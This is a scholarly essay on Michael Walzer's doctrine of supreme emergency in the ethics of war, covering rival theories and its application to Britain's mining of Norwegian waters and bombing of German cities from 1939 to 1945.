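# Supreme emergency and extinction risk as grounds for overriding moral constraints on force

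## What a supreme emergency is and which moral rules it is said to override

In the ethics of war, the doctrine of supreme emergency holds that a political community in imminent danger of an extreme kind, such as massacre or enslavement, may do what morality otherwise forbids, even deliberately kill civilians. Winston Churchill used the phrase in 1939 to describe Britain's position at the start of the war with Germany, and the American political philosopher Michael Walzer later built a moral argument on it. Walzer devoted a chapter to the idea in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and returned to it in *Emergency ethics* (1988), a lecture at the US Air Force Academy that was reprinted in his collection *Arguing About War* (2004).

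Most later discussion starts from these two texts, and much of it is hostile. Writers have also extended the reasoning well beyond wars between states, to epidemics and to the possibility that a new technology kills every human being. The subject throughout is what morality permits, not what the law permits. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, makes the same distinction. He reads Walzer as proposing no change to the laws of war, but thinking aloud about what ought to happen when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints are no longer viable.

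### The rules at issue

Just war theory, a tradition that goes back at least to Augustine, holds that war is bad but sometimes justifiable, and that even a justified war has moral limits. Its rules on starting a war (in Latin, *jus ad bellum*) require a just cause such as self-defence, a right intention, a decision by a legitimate authority, a reasonable hope of success, gains that outweigh the losses, and no other means left to try. Its rules on fighting a war (*jus in bello*) require soldiers to aim only at legitimate targets and to use force in proportion to the purpose of the operation. An army defending its country against invasion can still commit crimes, and an invading army can obey the rules on fighting, because innocent people have the same rights against soldiers on both sides.

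A moral constraint, in this literature, is a rule against doing certain things even when breaking it would bring better results. Walzer is mainly concerned with noncombatant immunity, the rule against deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting. This rule still allows some attacks that kill civilians. Just war theorists use the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, to separate deaths that a commander intends from deaths that he merely foresees. He may bomb a munitions works knowing that some of the neighbours will die, if the target is important enough to justify their deaths, but he may not bomb the neighbours to frighten their government. Walzer thinks this doctrine is too lax because it is easy not to intend a death. He also requires soldiers to take positive steps to spare civilians and to accept some risk to their own lives in doing so. Bellamy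 (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, traces this demand to Walzer's belief that civilians hold their immunity as a fundamental right, not as a privilege that armies grant them by custom.

Another rule protects states by forbidding any state to attack one that has not attacked it. The rule covers neutral countries, whose citizens have a right to stay out of other people's wars, and rivals who may become dangerous one day. Writers usually distinguish pre-emptive force, which responds to an attack about to happen, from preventive force, which responds to a danger expected later. Walzer accepts some pre-emptive strikes and rejects preventive war. In a 2006 preface about the invasion of Iraq, he argued that states must respond to the evil a regime is doing, not the evil it is capable of doing. He allowed what he called force short of war, such as embargoes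 and no-fly zones, against brutal regimes with a record of aggression or massacre, arguing that these measures lack the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of a full war.

The last rule is the ban on private violence, which forbids individuals and self-appointed groups to use deadly force for public ends, however good. In just war theory, this ban is part of the requirement of legitimate authority. Ordinary morality makes a narrow exception for self-defence. A person whose life is in danger may strike the attacker but may not kill a bystander, even if nothing else will save him. Walzer accepts all of this, which makes it awkward for him to explain how a community can be entitled to do what none of its members could do alone.

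### Walzer's two conditions

Walzer introduces the problem with a battle of 638 BC. The Duke of Sung, a Chinese feudal ruler, refused to attack an enemy army while it was fording a river or forming its lines on the bank, and then lost. Mao Zedong dismissed this as "asinine ethics". Walzer describes four ways to resolve the conflict between winning a just war and fighting it well. People can set the rules aside, as Mao did. They can relax the rules gradually, allowing soldiers to do more the better their cause is, which Walzer calls the sliding scale. They can keep the rules whatever the consequences. Finally, they can keep the rules until catastrophe is imminent and then break them. Walzer defends this last position, under the maxim "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall".

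Of the rival views, Walzer takes the most trouble over the sliding scale because decent people find it tempting. He objects that it erodes civilians' rights from the first day of any war that someone believes to be just, and nearly everyone who fights believes that of their own war. Soldiers can then justify terrible acts to themselves. He thinks a single high threshold at least protects those rights until the end.

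Walzer holds that the moral rules of war may give way only when a danger is both close and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A grave danger that lies far off does not qualify, nor does the imminent loss of something a country could live without. He requires both conditions because people at war rarely agree on how serious their danger is, and so they treat its closeness as enough. His example is Stanley Baldwin, the British politician, who wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer rejects this comparison between individuals and nations. He replies that individuals do not always strike at the innocent to save themselves, and often have a duty to accept the risk. He adds that a nation's back may be to the wall when it stands to lose a province or pay an indemnity, but that this is far less serious than facing the murder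 of millions.

Walzer's most extreme example is Nazism, which he describes as an ultimate threat to everything decent in human life, with consequences beyond calculation had it won. His 1988 lecture says more generally that a supreme emergency exists when a community's deepest values and its collective survival are in imminent danger. This condition is unclear, because a people can lose its independence and its way of life while nearly all its members stay alive. *‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* cites Henry Shue for a stricter reading, on which the extermination or enslavement of a people might qualify but the loss of political independence would not. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds Walzer's account too vague to accept as it stands and replaces it with a narrower "moral disaster" view, on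 which killing civilians remains almost absolutely wrong.

Even grave and imminent danger does not justify overriding moral rules while other means of fighting and winning remain. Walzer divides this condition of necessity into a strategic claim, that only this act will avert the defeat, and a moral claim, that this defeat must not happen. Leaders who plead necessity usually conflate the two. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in August 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg admitted to the Reichstag that the invasion was wrong and pleaded that "necessity knows no law". Walzer credits his frankness but rejects the strategic claim, because Germany had other ways to defend its territory. The General Staff's march through Belgium was the most expedient route to a quick victory over France.

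Walzer holds that a community may kill innocent people to survive a supreme emergency, though an individual may not do so to save his own life, and he admits that this difference is hard to justify. He considers whether it rests on numbers, since a nation contains more people than the act would kill, but doubts this because it would give large nations more extensive rights than small ones. In the end he says that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples die or become slaves is "literally unbearable". He adds that political leaders may sacrifice themselves for the moral law, but not their countrymen. Critics have charged him with ranking communities above persons. *‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* offers a more sympathetic reading, on which Walzer values communities only for the sake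 of their members, whose identities and moral world the community has formed. Even if that reading is right, it explains why losing a community gravely harms its members, but not why this harm entitles them to kill innocent outsiders when the loss of their own lives one by one would not.

A leader in this position never knows that killing innocent people will work. Walzer describes the choice as wagering this definite crime against an immeasurable evil. He permits the wager only to someone who has studied the case closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives, and whose fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving. He declines to put numbers on any of this, but says the bombing of German cities was more justifiable the more certain a Nazi victory looked without it.

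### Overridden but not cancelled

Walzer holds that the victims keep their full rights when a leader makes this wager. The leader has to override those rights because nothing has weakened them. The people he kills have done nothing to lose their protection, and he wrongs them. On the sliding scale, by contrast, the victims' rights weaken. Under the doctrine that soldiers on the just side may do anything useful, the victims lose their rights entirely, and the enemy bears all the blame.

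A leader who overrides a moral rule in a supreme emergency may be right to do so, yet still commit a wrong and carry real guilt for it. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, after an essay that Walzer published in 1973. Many readers find the idea contradictory, because they think an act that was right on balance calls for regret but not guilt. Walzer's defenders can reply that someone who breaks a solemn promise to one person to save another from harm has, on most accounts, done the right thing but still owes the first person something. Guilt of this kind is also useful, because a leader who expects to bear it has a reason to look again for an alternative.

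Other philosophers accept the idea of dirty hands but dispute where Walzer applies it. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu objects that Walzer reserves the idea for intentional killing, although leaders who knowingly cause the deaths of innocent people as a side effect already face the same predicament. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that a supreme emergency is only one important instance of a familiar situation, in which someone violates the rights of people he owes a general duty in order to protect people he owes a specific one. On Coleman's view, the rules for such cases are already well understood, and a supreme emergency makes leaders' hands no dirtier than war already does. Both arguments make supreme emergencies less exceptional than Walzer claims. If Neu is right, much of ordinary warfare needs the excuse that Walzer reserves for these rare cases.

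In the 1988 lecture Walzer calls his position the "utilitarianism of extremity", which he contrasts with a "rights normality". Once the emergency is real, leaders are free to do whatever is militarily necessary, "so long as what we do doesn't produce an even worse disaster". Apart from usefulness, that is the only limit left. It is harder to apply than it sounds, because people in a crisis are badly placed to foresee what their remedies will do. It is also unclear what counts as worse. The only way to save one small community might be an act that kills far more people than the community contains, scattered over many countries, none of which is close to being destroyed. The remedy is then the worse disaster if we count lives, but not if we count communities. Walzer's emphasis on communities pushes him towards the second answer, which is very hard to believe.

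### Absolutism, consequentialism and the threshold between them

Absolutism is the view that nobody may break certain moral constraints, whatever the consequences. Its best-known modern defender is the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1956 opposed Oxford's award of an honorary degree to Harry Truman because he had ordered the atomic bombings of Japan. She argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder, however good the end. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she added that anyone who would even consider deliberately executing an innocent man for the sake of good enough results already shows a corrupt mind. Absolutists hold that a leader who refuses to murder is not responsible for the disaster that others then cause.

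Bellamy defends an unconditional ban on deliberate attacks on civilians, but he is not a pacifist, and he gives commanders wide latitude within the ban. In an extreme emergency they may run greater risks with civilian lives, provided that the deaths are foreseen consequences of attacks on military targets. He thinks that leaders who look hard will always find a morally better course than massacre, and often a strategically better one. His case depends heavily on this claim, because it lets him avoid the situation in which absolutism is hardest to accept, where only the murder of a few can save a people from extermination. Walzer addresses that situation when he remarks that few people find it plausible to do justice though the heavens fall. His remark reports what people believe, so an absolutist can reply that most people are wrong.

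Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, does not need a doctrine of emergency. A consequentialist applies the same test in a crisis as on any other day, and needs no special permission to kill civilians if doing so would save more lives. In his lecture, Walzer makes a practical objection to letting leaders reason this way in war. They have to assign values where no common scale exists, and they exaggerate the benefits to their own side and discount the harm to the other. Soon they give enemy lives a negative value, first those of soldiers in combat, then those of workers in war industries, then those of everyone who supports them. Walzer thinks only a sense that some acts are taboo makes anyone stop. A careful consequentialist would answer that leaders should calculate more soundly, or follow firm rules because they calculate so badly. This reply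 is fair, but anyone who gives it concedes that in war the calculation should seldom be left to the people who have to fight.

Threshold deontology, which lies between these two, is the view that constraints hold until the harm of respecting them passes some very high level. Deontology is the general name for theories on which some acts are wrong in themselves. A threshold deontologist might forbid killing one innocent person to save five, or a hundred, but permit it to save a city. Walzer's doctrine is a version of this view in which the threshold is the destruction of a community rather than a number of deaths.

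Critics ask first how anyone could choose the threshold. If killing one person is permissible to save ten thousand others, it seems strange that killing one to save 9,999 should be murder. In 2000 the legal philosopher Larry Alexander showed that a threshold can have odd results. If the number of people in danger is one short of it, an agent could push one more person into danger, which would make it permissible to kill the innocent person and rescue everybody else, including the newcomer. The usual reply is that there are clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary, just as there are heaps of sand even though nobody can say which grain turns a pile into a heap. Walzer takes this line when he says that the calculation needs no great precision. A jury in a capital case does not look for a 51 percent probability of guilt, and a supreme emergency, like proof of guilt, has to be overwhelming.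 This reply works well against the puzzle about single digits. It helps less when someone has to decide a real case near the boundary, and a leader with a motive to believe that the boundary has been crossed can easily do so.

The charge of incoherence is more serious. If consequences can justify killing the innocent at the extreme, they must also matter morally below it, and it is unclear why they do not justify killing there too. Bellamy presses this against Walzer. A theory founded on individual rights, he argues, ends by ranking the defence of a political community above those rights, and becomes very hard to distinguish from the utilitarianism that Walzer denounces. One answer is that a constraint can have great weight without having infinite weight. Another is that the threshold marks a difference in kind, since a leader may break a moral rule only to prevent the destruction of the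 institutions and shared life on which all moral rules depend. The exception then serves the same end as the rule. Walzer offers neither answer in full. He says that he cannot reconcile individual rights with utilitarianism and that the opposition between them is a feature of moral reality. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, thinks this is consistent with the rest of Walzer's philosophy, which is pluralist about the sources of value and sceptical of abstract theory as a guide to urgent political questions.

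Bellamy's charge exaggerates what the doctrine permits. A utilitarian would allow the bombing of a city whenever it shortened a war and saved lives on balance. Walzer forbids this except in a supreme emergency, so the two views disagree about nearly all actual cases. Bellamy's charge is stronger when there is a supreme emergency, because Walzer then has no argument left that starts from the rights of the people who die.

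### Rawls and Orend

John Rawls adopted Walzer's exception in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) but limited it to constitutional democracies, because of what their defeat would mean for civilised life. He counts Britain's position against Nazi Germany as a supreme emergency and, as Bellamy notes, uses the same standard to condemn the atomic attacks on Japan, since the United States faced nothing comparable in 1945. The restriction prevents tyrants from invoking the exception to save their regimes. It also excludes peoples who are neither tyrannical nor democratic, although Rawls grants them a right to fight in self-defence and they would lose as much as a democracy if they were exterminated. If preventing massacre justifies the exception, the form of government should not matter, but if defending free institutions justifies it, a democracy might claim it when facing conquest without slaughter.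 Waldron also asks whether an enemy could invoke the exception.

The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend disagrees with Walzer about what the exception does. He treats a supreme emergency as a moral tragedy, in which "each viable option you face involves a severe moral violation". Killing the innocent is wrong, and so is abandoning one's own people to slaughter, so neither is morally permitted. A community in this position can still act on prudence, its concern for its own survival, and Orend holds that it then has an excuse, though not a justification. In criminal law, a person who kills in self-defence is justified and did nothing wrong, whereas a person who kills under unbearable duress did wrong but may escape blame. Orend's version applies to natural threats as readily as to enemies, because the excuse depends on the desperation of the people in danger and not on anyone's aggression.

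Orend's account is more honest than Walzer's about the victims, because it holds that they suffer an injustice that nothing makes right. It is less useful to the person deciding, because courts and historians weigh excuses after the event, while a minister who asks in advance whether he may order an attack learns only that he will do wrong either way. Bellamy denies that the situation is a tragedy, since a tragedy requires that no permissible course exists, and he believes leaders can always permissibly confine attacks to military targets. Orend considers it unrealistic and unreasonable to demand that leaders follow the rules in all circumstances. Their disagreement is partly philosophical and partly historical, since it also depends on what choices leaders in extreme danger have really had.

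### Six questions for the cases

Walzer's texts supply most of the conditions that a claim of supreme emergency must meet, and the general rules on going to war supply the rest.

- Gravity: would the danger, if it came about, mean massacre, enslavement or the end of a people, as opposed to a defeat that its members could survive and recover from?
- Imminence: is the danger close enough that waiting would remove the last chance to act? A fear about what someone may do years later belongs to prevention, which Walzer rejects as a ground for war.
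- Necessity: have the people who want to break the constraint tried or seriously examined every other way to avert the danger, including ways that are slower or cost them more?
- Chance of success: is there good reason to think that this act would avert the danger? Killing innocent people to no effect adds a crime to a catastrophe.
- No worse disaster: could the act bring about something as bad as the danger or worse, through retaliation, escalation or the example it gives to others?
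- Who judges: does the person who declares the emergency have authority to act for those in danger, and would a detached observer, with no stake in the outcome, agree that it exists? Walzer warns against leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed".

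## Churchill's emergency: Norwegian waters and German cities, 1939 to 1945

Walzer tested his doctrine on Britain's decisions to mine the waters of neutral Norway and to bomb German cities during the war against Nazi Germany. He condemned the mining. He defended the bombing that took place up to the summer of 1942 and condemned the bombing after that. Churchill used the words "supreme emergency" about the mining, five months before Germany attacked France.

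### Iron ore and the law of neutrality

Germany got a large part of its iron ore from mines at Gällivare in northern Sweden. In summer, ships loaded the ore at Luleå on the Baltic. In winter the sea there froze, so trains carried the ore to Narvik, an ice-free Norwegian port. German ships then took it south through the Leads, a channel along the coast inside Norway's territorial waters. Norway was neutral, so the British navy had no right to stop them there. Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, wanted to lay small minefields in the Leads to force the ships into the open sea, where the navy could seize them.

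Churchill made the case in a Cabinet memorandum dated 16 December 1939 (Churchill Archives Centre, 1939), which he later printed in his war memoir *The Gathering Storm* (1948; Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019). He argued that Britain was fighting to restore the rule of law, and that its defeat would end the independence of every small country in Europe. He concluded that Britain had a right, and even a duty, to temporarily suspend some of the laws it was fighting for. The letter of those laws, he wrote, "must not in supreme emergency obstruct those who are charged with" enforcing them. He thought it irrational to let Germany benefit both from breaking the law and from its opponents' respect for it.

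Bellamy dates Churchill's argument from supreme emergency to 1940 and connects it with the bombing of German cities. Both points are mistaken, since the phrase already appears in the December 1939 memorandum, which is about ore ships. Churchill used the words again in a broadcast on 19 May 1940, which may explain the confusion. In the text published by the International Churchill Society (1940), he was speaking of the coming battle for Britain and the effort the government would demand from its own people. He then mentioned property and hours of work, but not bombing.

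Churchill also set a limit in 1939 that later users of the phrase "supreme emergency" have dropped. He defended only a "technical infringement" of the law, and only "so long as it is unaccompanied by inhumanity of any kind". Deliberately killing civilians would fail that test, so nobody can fairly cite the memorandum to justify it. It is less clear whether his own plan passed. He called the mining bloodless, and the mines themselves might have been. But he expected Germany to retaliate, and he wrote that Britain had "more to gain than lose by a German attack upon Norway or Sweden", without weighing the harm to the people who lived there.

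### The mining of April 1940

The Cabinet discussed the memorandum on 22 December but did not act on it, because ministers hoped to curb the ore trade by other means. According to the British official history, when Churchill first asked to mine the Leads in September, it still seemed possible that trade agreements with the Scandinavian states would sharply reduce the ore exports. The Soviet Union's attack on Finland then offered another way to stop them. The government planned an expedition to help the Finns by way of Narvik, in which, as Walzer notes, one battalion would have reached Finland while three divisions stayed behind along the ore route. The plan lapsed when Finland sued for peace in March 1940. The Cabinet approved the mining on 3 April, and the navy laid the mines on 8 April. Germany invaded Norway the next day.

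Walzer finds two arguments in Churchill's memorandum and rejects both. One is the sliding scale, on which the justice of Britain's cause gives it greater rights. Churchill wrote as though the rights he wanted to suspend belonged to Germany. Walzer answers that neutrality exists to protect the citizens of neutral countries, who had attacked nobody, and that Germany benefited only indirectly. Churchill could fairly urge the Norwegians to join the war, but he could not decide for them that their neutrality was over. He also promised that the suspension would be temporary, but anyone killed because of it would lose their rights permanently.

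The other argument for the mining is that Britain faced an emergency. Walzer accepts the moral half of this argument because he thinks the Allies had to defeat Nazism, so he judges Churchill less harshly than Bethmann Hollweg. He rejects the strategic half because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British had full confidence in their navy and were hoping for a quick victory, not trying to stave off defeat. He calls the mining an act of expediency, in which Britain overrode other people's rights at the outset instead of as a last resort.

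Churchill's papers support this verdict. On Christmas Day 1939, nine days after the memorandum, he wrote to the head of the navy, Admiral Dudley Pound, that Britain's position compared very favourably with that of 1914. He also suspected that the Kaiser's Germany had been a much tougher opponent than Hitler's. In his memoirs he complains that nothing relevant changed between September 1939, when he first proposed the mining, and April 1940, when the Cabinet agreed to it. He meant to criticise the delay as foolish, but a danger that stays the same for seven months is hard to call imminent. On 5 April the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told a party meeting that he felt ten times as confident of victory as at the start of the war.

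The mining was also unlikely to achieve what Churchill claimed for it, because mines in the Leads could stop only the winter ore traffic. He thought cutting off all Swedish ore until the end of 1940 would be worth a major victory in battle and might even decide the war, and Hitler also feared losing the ore. But Churchill acknowledged in the memorandum that the Baltic route would reopen in about May, and that Britain would then have to block Luleå too, perhaps with a minefield laid by submarines. By 8 April the thaw was only weeks away. People in London had doubts at the time. In *Mr S M Bruce High Commissioner in London*, a cable to the Australian prime minister, Stanley Bruce reported that action against the Narvik supplies looked unwise, since it would be relatively ineffective and might give Germany an excuse to move against Sweden.

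A better defence of the mining is that it was a minor breach and so did not need a supreme emergency to justify it. Anthony Eden came close to this view in *Mr A Eden U K Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs*, another cable to the Australian prime minister. He thought Germany's violations at sea might free Britain from the strict letter of the law where its vital interests were at stake, provided that British action did not endanger any neutral state or its citizens. This is a reasonable rule for small breaches, but the mining did not satisfy it, because Churchill expected and even hoped for a German response on Norwegian soil.

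Churchill's impatience with the law was not unique to the danger of 1939. In The Spectator's *Iron-Ore Cargoes and the Law* (1940), published three days before the mining, an international lawyer pointed out that Churchill's public complaints about violated legal conventions strikingly resembled a 1915 speech by H. H. Asquith, then prime minister. Asquith had refused to let "judicial meshes" strangle Britain's measures against German trade. A British government had therefore made much the same plea against the Kaiser's Germany, a regime with which Walzer thinks a negotiated peace might have been morally imaginable.

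Germany occupied Norway and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war. It is unclear how far the British plans contributed to the invasion. Walzer thinks it was a response to months of British planning, which Hitler's agents had observed. If so, Britain helped to bring a disaster on people who had no part in the quarrel. Harmon (1991), in *Are We Beasts?*, a study of Churchill's bombing policy for the US Naval War College, says that Germany already planned to seize the country, in which case the mining did the Norwegians little harm but gained the British nothing. Either way, the mining gave Germany a talking point. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940), dated the day of the invasion, the German government accused Britain and France of disregarding the elementary rules of international law.

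After the war the Allies charged German leaders at Nuremberg with planning aggression against Norway. Walzer thinks Britain should then have admitted that its own mining had broken the law. In 1949 Lord Hankey, a former member of the War Cabinet, asked in Parliament whether the tribunal had received four of Churchill's papers on Norway, including the December memorandum. A Foreign Office minister replied that he could find no trace of it (Hansard 1949). This does not prove that anyone hid the papers. But on Walzer's account of dirty hands, a government that overrides the rights of innocent people owes them at least an open acknowledgement, which the Norwegians did not get.

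### How Britain came to bomb cities

In 1917 Churchill wrote that terror from the air would probably not force a population to surrender, since German raids had roused the British instead of cowing them. In September 1939 he urged the Cabinet to attack only strictly military targets separate from the civilian population. Harmon and Walzer between them trace how the government loosened this restraint.

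- On 12 May 1940, two days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, the War Cabinet agreed that its "previously held scruples" about bombing Germany no longer bound it. Three days later it authorised attacks on suitable military objectives there.
- In June 1940 a directive to Bomber Command, the air force's heavy bomber arm, still required crews to identify their targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing.
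- On 25 August 1940, the night after German bombs first fell on central London, Churchill sent bombers to Berlin. Germany then began the Blitz, which killed 14,000 civilians in two months.
- In October 1940 Churchill let crews who could not find their assigned target bomb any other appropriate one.
- In November 1940, after a German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received instructions to aim simply at the centre of a city. Its first area attack, on Mannheim, followed in December.
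- On 14 February 1942 a new directive made the morale of German civilians, and of industrial workers in particular, the main object of the bombing.

The reasons for these changes were partly technical. In daylight, German fighters shot down about a tenth of the bombers on a typical raid, so the crews flew at night, when they could seldom find anything smaller than a large town. In 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, measured their accuracy from photographs taken during raids. As Walzer summarises the results, about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. That is roughly one in five of the aircraft sent out, and a circle five miles in radius covers more than 75 square miles. After the Butt Report, nobody could honestly say that Bomber Command was destroying factories and hitting houses by accident.

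The directive of February 1942 turned this weakness into policy by telling crews to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. In March Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), gave a rationale for it. He had noticed that British workers suffered most from German raids when they lost their homes, and he calculated that bombing could make a third of all Germans homeless by 1943. Officials called this "dehousing". Other scientists attacked his figures at the time. Arthur Harris, who had taken over Bomber Command later in February, already believed that destroying cities would win the war.

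Walzer writes that the British policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Harmon writes that bombing killed or wounded about a million civilians, left seven and a half million people homeless, and ruined a fifth of all German homes. American aircraft also bombed German cities, so these totals probably overstate Britain's share.

### Walzer's defence of the early bombing

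France surrendered in June 1940, and for the next two years, as Walzer puts it, Hitler's armies were everywhere triumphant. Germany had driven the British army off the continent, and the navy could not reach the German interior. In July 1940 Churchill wrote that he saw only one sure path to victory, an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. In September he said that the bombers alone provided the means of victory. Walzer thinks nobody had a right to such certainty, so he asks only what a leader should have done if not bombing cities would have radically reduced the chance that Germany would ever lose. He answers that between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942 the leader had to make the wager and bomb.

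Walzer does not accept weaker excuses as part of the justification for bombing German cities. Churchill often defended the raids as repayment for the Blitz, and told an audience in 1941 that Londoners, if asked, would vote to give the Germans more than they had received. But an opinion poll that year found that only 45 percent of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in rural northern districts that German bombers had hardly touched. Walzer also asks his readers to imagine that victory had required Britain to destroy French cities in the same way. Most people would find that much harder to accept, although French and German children have the same claim not to be killed. Anyone who accepts the bombing of Hamburg but not of Lyon is assuming that German civilians had somehow lost their rights.

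Bellamy objects that Walzer's case rests on two fictions, that Britain stood alone and that its only remaining option was to bomb cities. Britain in fact had help from Australia, Canada, India and the resistance movements in Europe. This does not seem to matter much, because none of them could have beaten the German army in 1940, and Britain would have been in mortal danger even with their help. The objection about alternatives is far more serious, and Walzer half concedes it when he calls his own example a fantasy.

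The danger to Britain was greatest between June 1940 and June 1941, before Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Yet according to Harmon, Bomber Command's main targets throughout 1940 and 1941, and usually its only ones, were factories, ports, railways and other military objectives, even if the bombs often fell elsewhere. The directive that put civilian morale first came only in February 1942, about five months before the end of Walzer's period of emergency. By then the Soviet Union had been fighting for eight months and the United States for two. Britain therefore did rather little of the bombing that Walzer defends when his argument for it was strongest, and it adopted the policy in full when the argument was already failing. A defender can answer that the order to aim at city centres dates from November 1940, and that in early 1942 the Soviet Union might still have collapsed. That is true,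 but it rests the case on a possible future danger and weakens the claim that Britain had nobody else to rely on.

### Necessity and the chance of success

The bombers could have been used in other ways. Harris resisted repeated requests to use them to support troops and ships, and some officers wanted to postpone the offensive until it could hit military targets. Walzer mentions these proposals and grants that the ordinary rules of war would have required the postponement. He reports Harris's belief that tactical bombing could not stop Hitler, but Harris commanded the force that stood to lose its main task, and others who knew as much disagreed with him.

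Bellamy's rule of attacking only military targets would have made less difference in 1941 than it seems. Crews mostly missed by more than five miles, so they would have killed many of the same people whatever they aimed at, and would usually have left a targeted factory standing. Deaths on that scale are permissible as a side effect only if the military gain is large enough, and the gain was small. Following Bellamy's rule honestly would have meant bombing Germany much less until the equipment improved. By 1944 it had improved, and precision attacks were an important part of the British effort. Walzer notes that many experts think the Allies could have ended the war sooner by concentrating on oil refineries.

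Churchill had called bombing the one sure path to victory, but he was already warning his staff before Harris took command in 1942 that the bomber was "not decisive", only a formidable way of injuring the enemy. So he no longer believed his earlier claim when the government formally adopted area bombing. His doubt matters because Walzer's wager is reasonable only for someone who thinks that killing the innocent will probably help to prevent the catastrophe. The German population did not rise against Hitler or force him to surrender.

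Political philosopher Sara Van Goozen makes the general version of this point in *Against Indiscriminate Killing Even in Supreme Emergencies*, published on Justice Everywhere. Research on whether attacks on civilians work has mixed results. They seem to fail most often where the enemy is strong, has its people's support and controls the news, and to succeed sometimes against weak and divided opponents. Only a strong enemy can threaten a community with destruction, so attacks on civilians are least likely to work in the cases where the doctrine would permit them. The argument fits Germany well, but much of the evidence comes from terrorist campaigns and reprisals against insurgents, which only loosely resemble the bombing of an industrial power. The evidence also concerns civilians' loyalty and not the other ways in which bombing can hurt an enemy.

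Harmon bases his defence of the policy largely on those other effects. Bombing damaged German industry, whatever it did to morale. It forced Germany to keep fighters at home that it could have used on the eastern front, and Churchill promised Stalin raids for that purpose. It also reassured the Soviet government that Britain was fighting. Russia had left the previous war in 1918, freeing a million German troops, and British leaders feared that it might do so again. When Churchill visited Moscow in August 1942, he could not offer an invasion of France that year, so he offered the bombing of cities instead. In the first years of the war, bombing also showed neutral countries and the British themselves that Germany was meeting resistance.

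These are substantial benefits, and a leader in 1942 could not know that German morale would hold. Harmon reports that many Nazi officials, questioned after the war, thought their people had come close to total demoralisation. He calls area bombing for much of the war a "tragic necessity", which a reasonable person could accept given the evil of the enemy and the imprecision of the weapons. But most of the benefits he lists did not depend on aiming at houses. German fighters, for example, had to meet the bombers whatever their target. The benefit that did depend on destroying cities was the effect on Stalin, and nobody can show that he would have made peace without it. Harmon also relies on the sliding scale, so readers who reject it have to discount part of his case.

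### What the government admitted

A 2008 historical study examined whether the British leaders who decided to bomb German cities believed they were in a supreme emergency. If they did, we might expect them to have used it to justify the bombing. The study's main finding is that they never openly admitted to targeting civilians, chiefly because they believed the British and American publics would not support it. Throughout the war, the government described the destruction of German cities as a by-product of attacks on industry. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, argued in 1943 that an entire industrial city was itself a military target. In February 1944, a minister assured the House of Lords that the air force had never indulged in pure terror raids.

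The study concluded that liberal societies, even when facing destruction, tend not to support relaxing the ban on killing civilians, and that the ban goes deeper than many people have supposed. The secrecy is good evidence that ministers thought so too. It is weaker evidence of what the public thought, because the public never had a chance to decide. Surveys in 1944 found that an overwhelming majority still believed the raids were aimed only at military targets. But Churchill had promised in a 1941 broadcast to make the German people "taste and gulp" a sharper dose of misery every month, and many of his listeners wanted reprisals. Perhaps, as Walzer suggests, people believed what they wished to believe. Official silence also doesn't reveal what ministers privately thought of the bombing. Churchill's memorandum of July 1940, with its talk of a single sure path, reads very much like the reasoning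 of a man who believed he had no choice.

The concealment also damages the plea because a claim of supreme emergency is supposed to convince a detached observer, who cannot assess a policy the government denies having. In 1940 Britain had good reasons not to publish an account of its weakness. By 1944 those reasons no longer applied, and the denials protected the policy from the people who might have asked whether it was still needed.

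### After the danger passed

In July 1942 Churchill recalled that when Britain was fighting alone, the government had answered every question about how it would win by saying that it would shatter Germany from the air. Since then, he wrote, the Russians had inflicted enormous injuries on the German army and the Americans had joined the war, and this had "rendered other possibilities open". But he thought it would be a mistake to give up the original idea. He wanted severe and ruthless bombing on an ever-increasing scale, which would make life intolerable for most Germans. Walzer regards the passage as decisive. Churchill had explained why the emergency was over and then asked for more of the measure that only the emergency could justify. The great majority of the civilians killed in the raids died after he wrote this.

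As conditions changed, Harris and others argued instead that bombing cities would shorten the war and save lives, especially those of Allied soldiers. Walzer replies that this argument is utilitarian and has nothing to do with averting a catastrophe. He finds it monstrous to kill hundreds of thousands of civilians to prevent an unknown but probably larger number of deaths. He also doubts the calculation, because it leaves out what a society loses when it gets used to massacre. A consequentialist need not accept that reply, because if the raids had saved more people than they killed, the people saved would have had as much to lose as the victims. But nobody has established that the raids did save more people than they killed, and some historians think they lengthened the war by diverting bombers from better targets.

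Harmon draws the line much later than Walzer. He thinks the Allies should have given up indiscriminate bombing in the last phases of the war, when they had more accurate methods and Germany was clearly losing. The heavy raids on the Ruhr and the firestorm at Hamburg, both in 1943, fall between the two dates. Churchill himself had doubts. In June 1943, while watching film of the Ruhr raids, he sat up and asked, "Are we beasts? Are we taking this too far?", but the raids continued. Walzer thinks most of the bombing was murder and Harmon thinks most of it was necessary, but they agree that it should have stopped by the closing months of the war.

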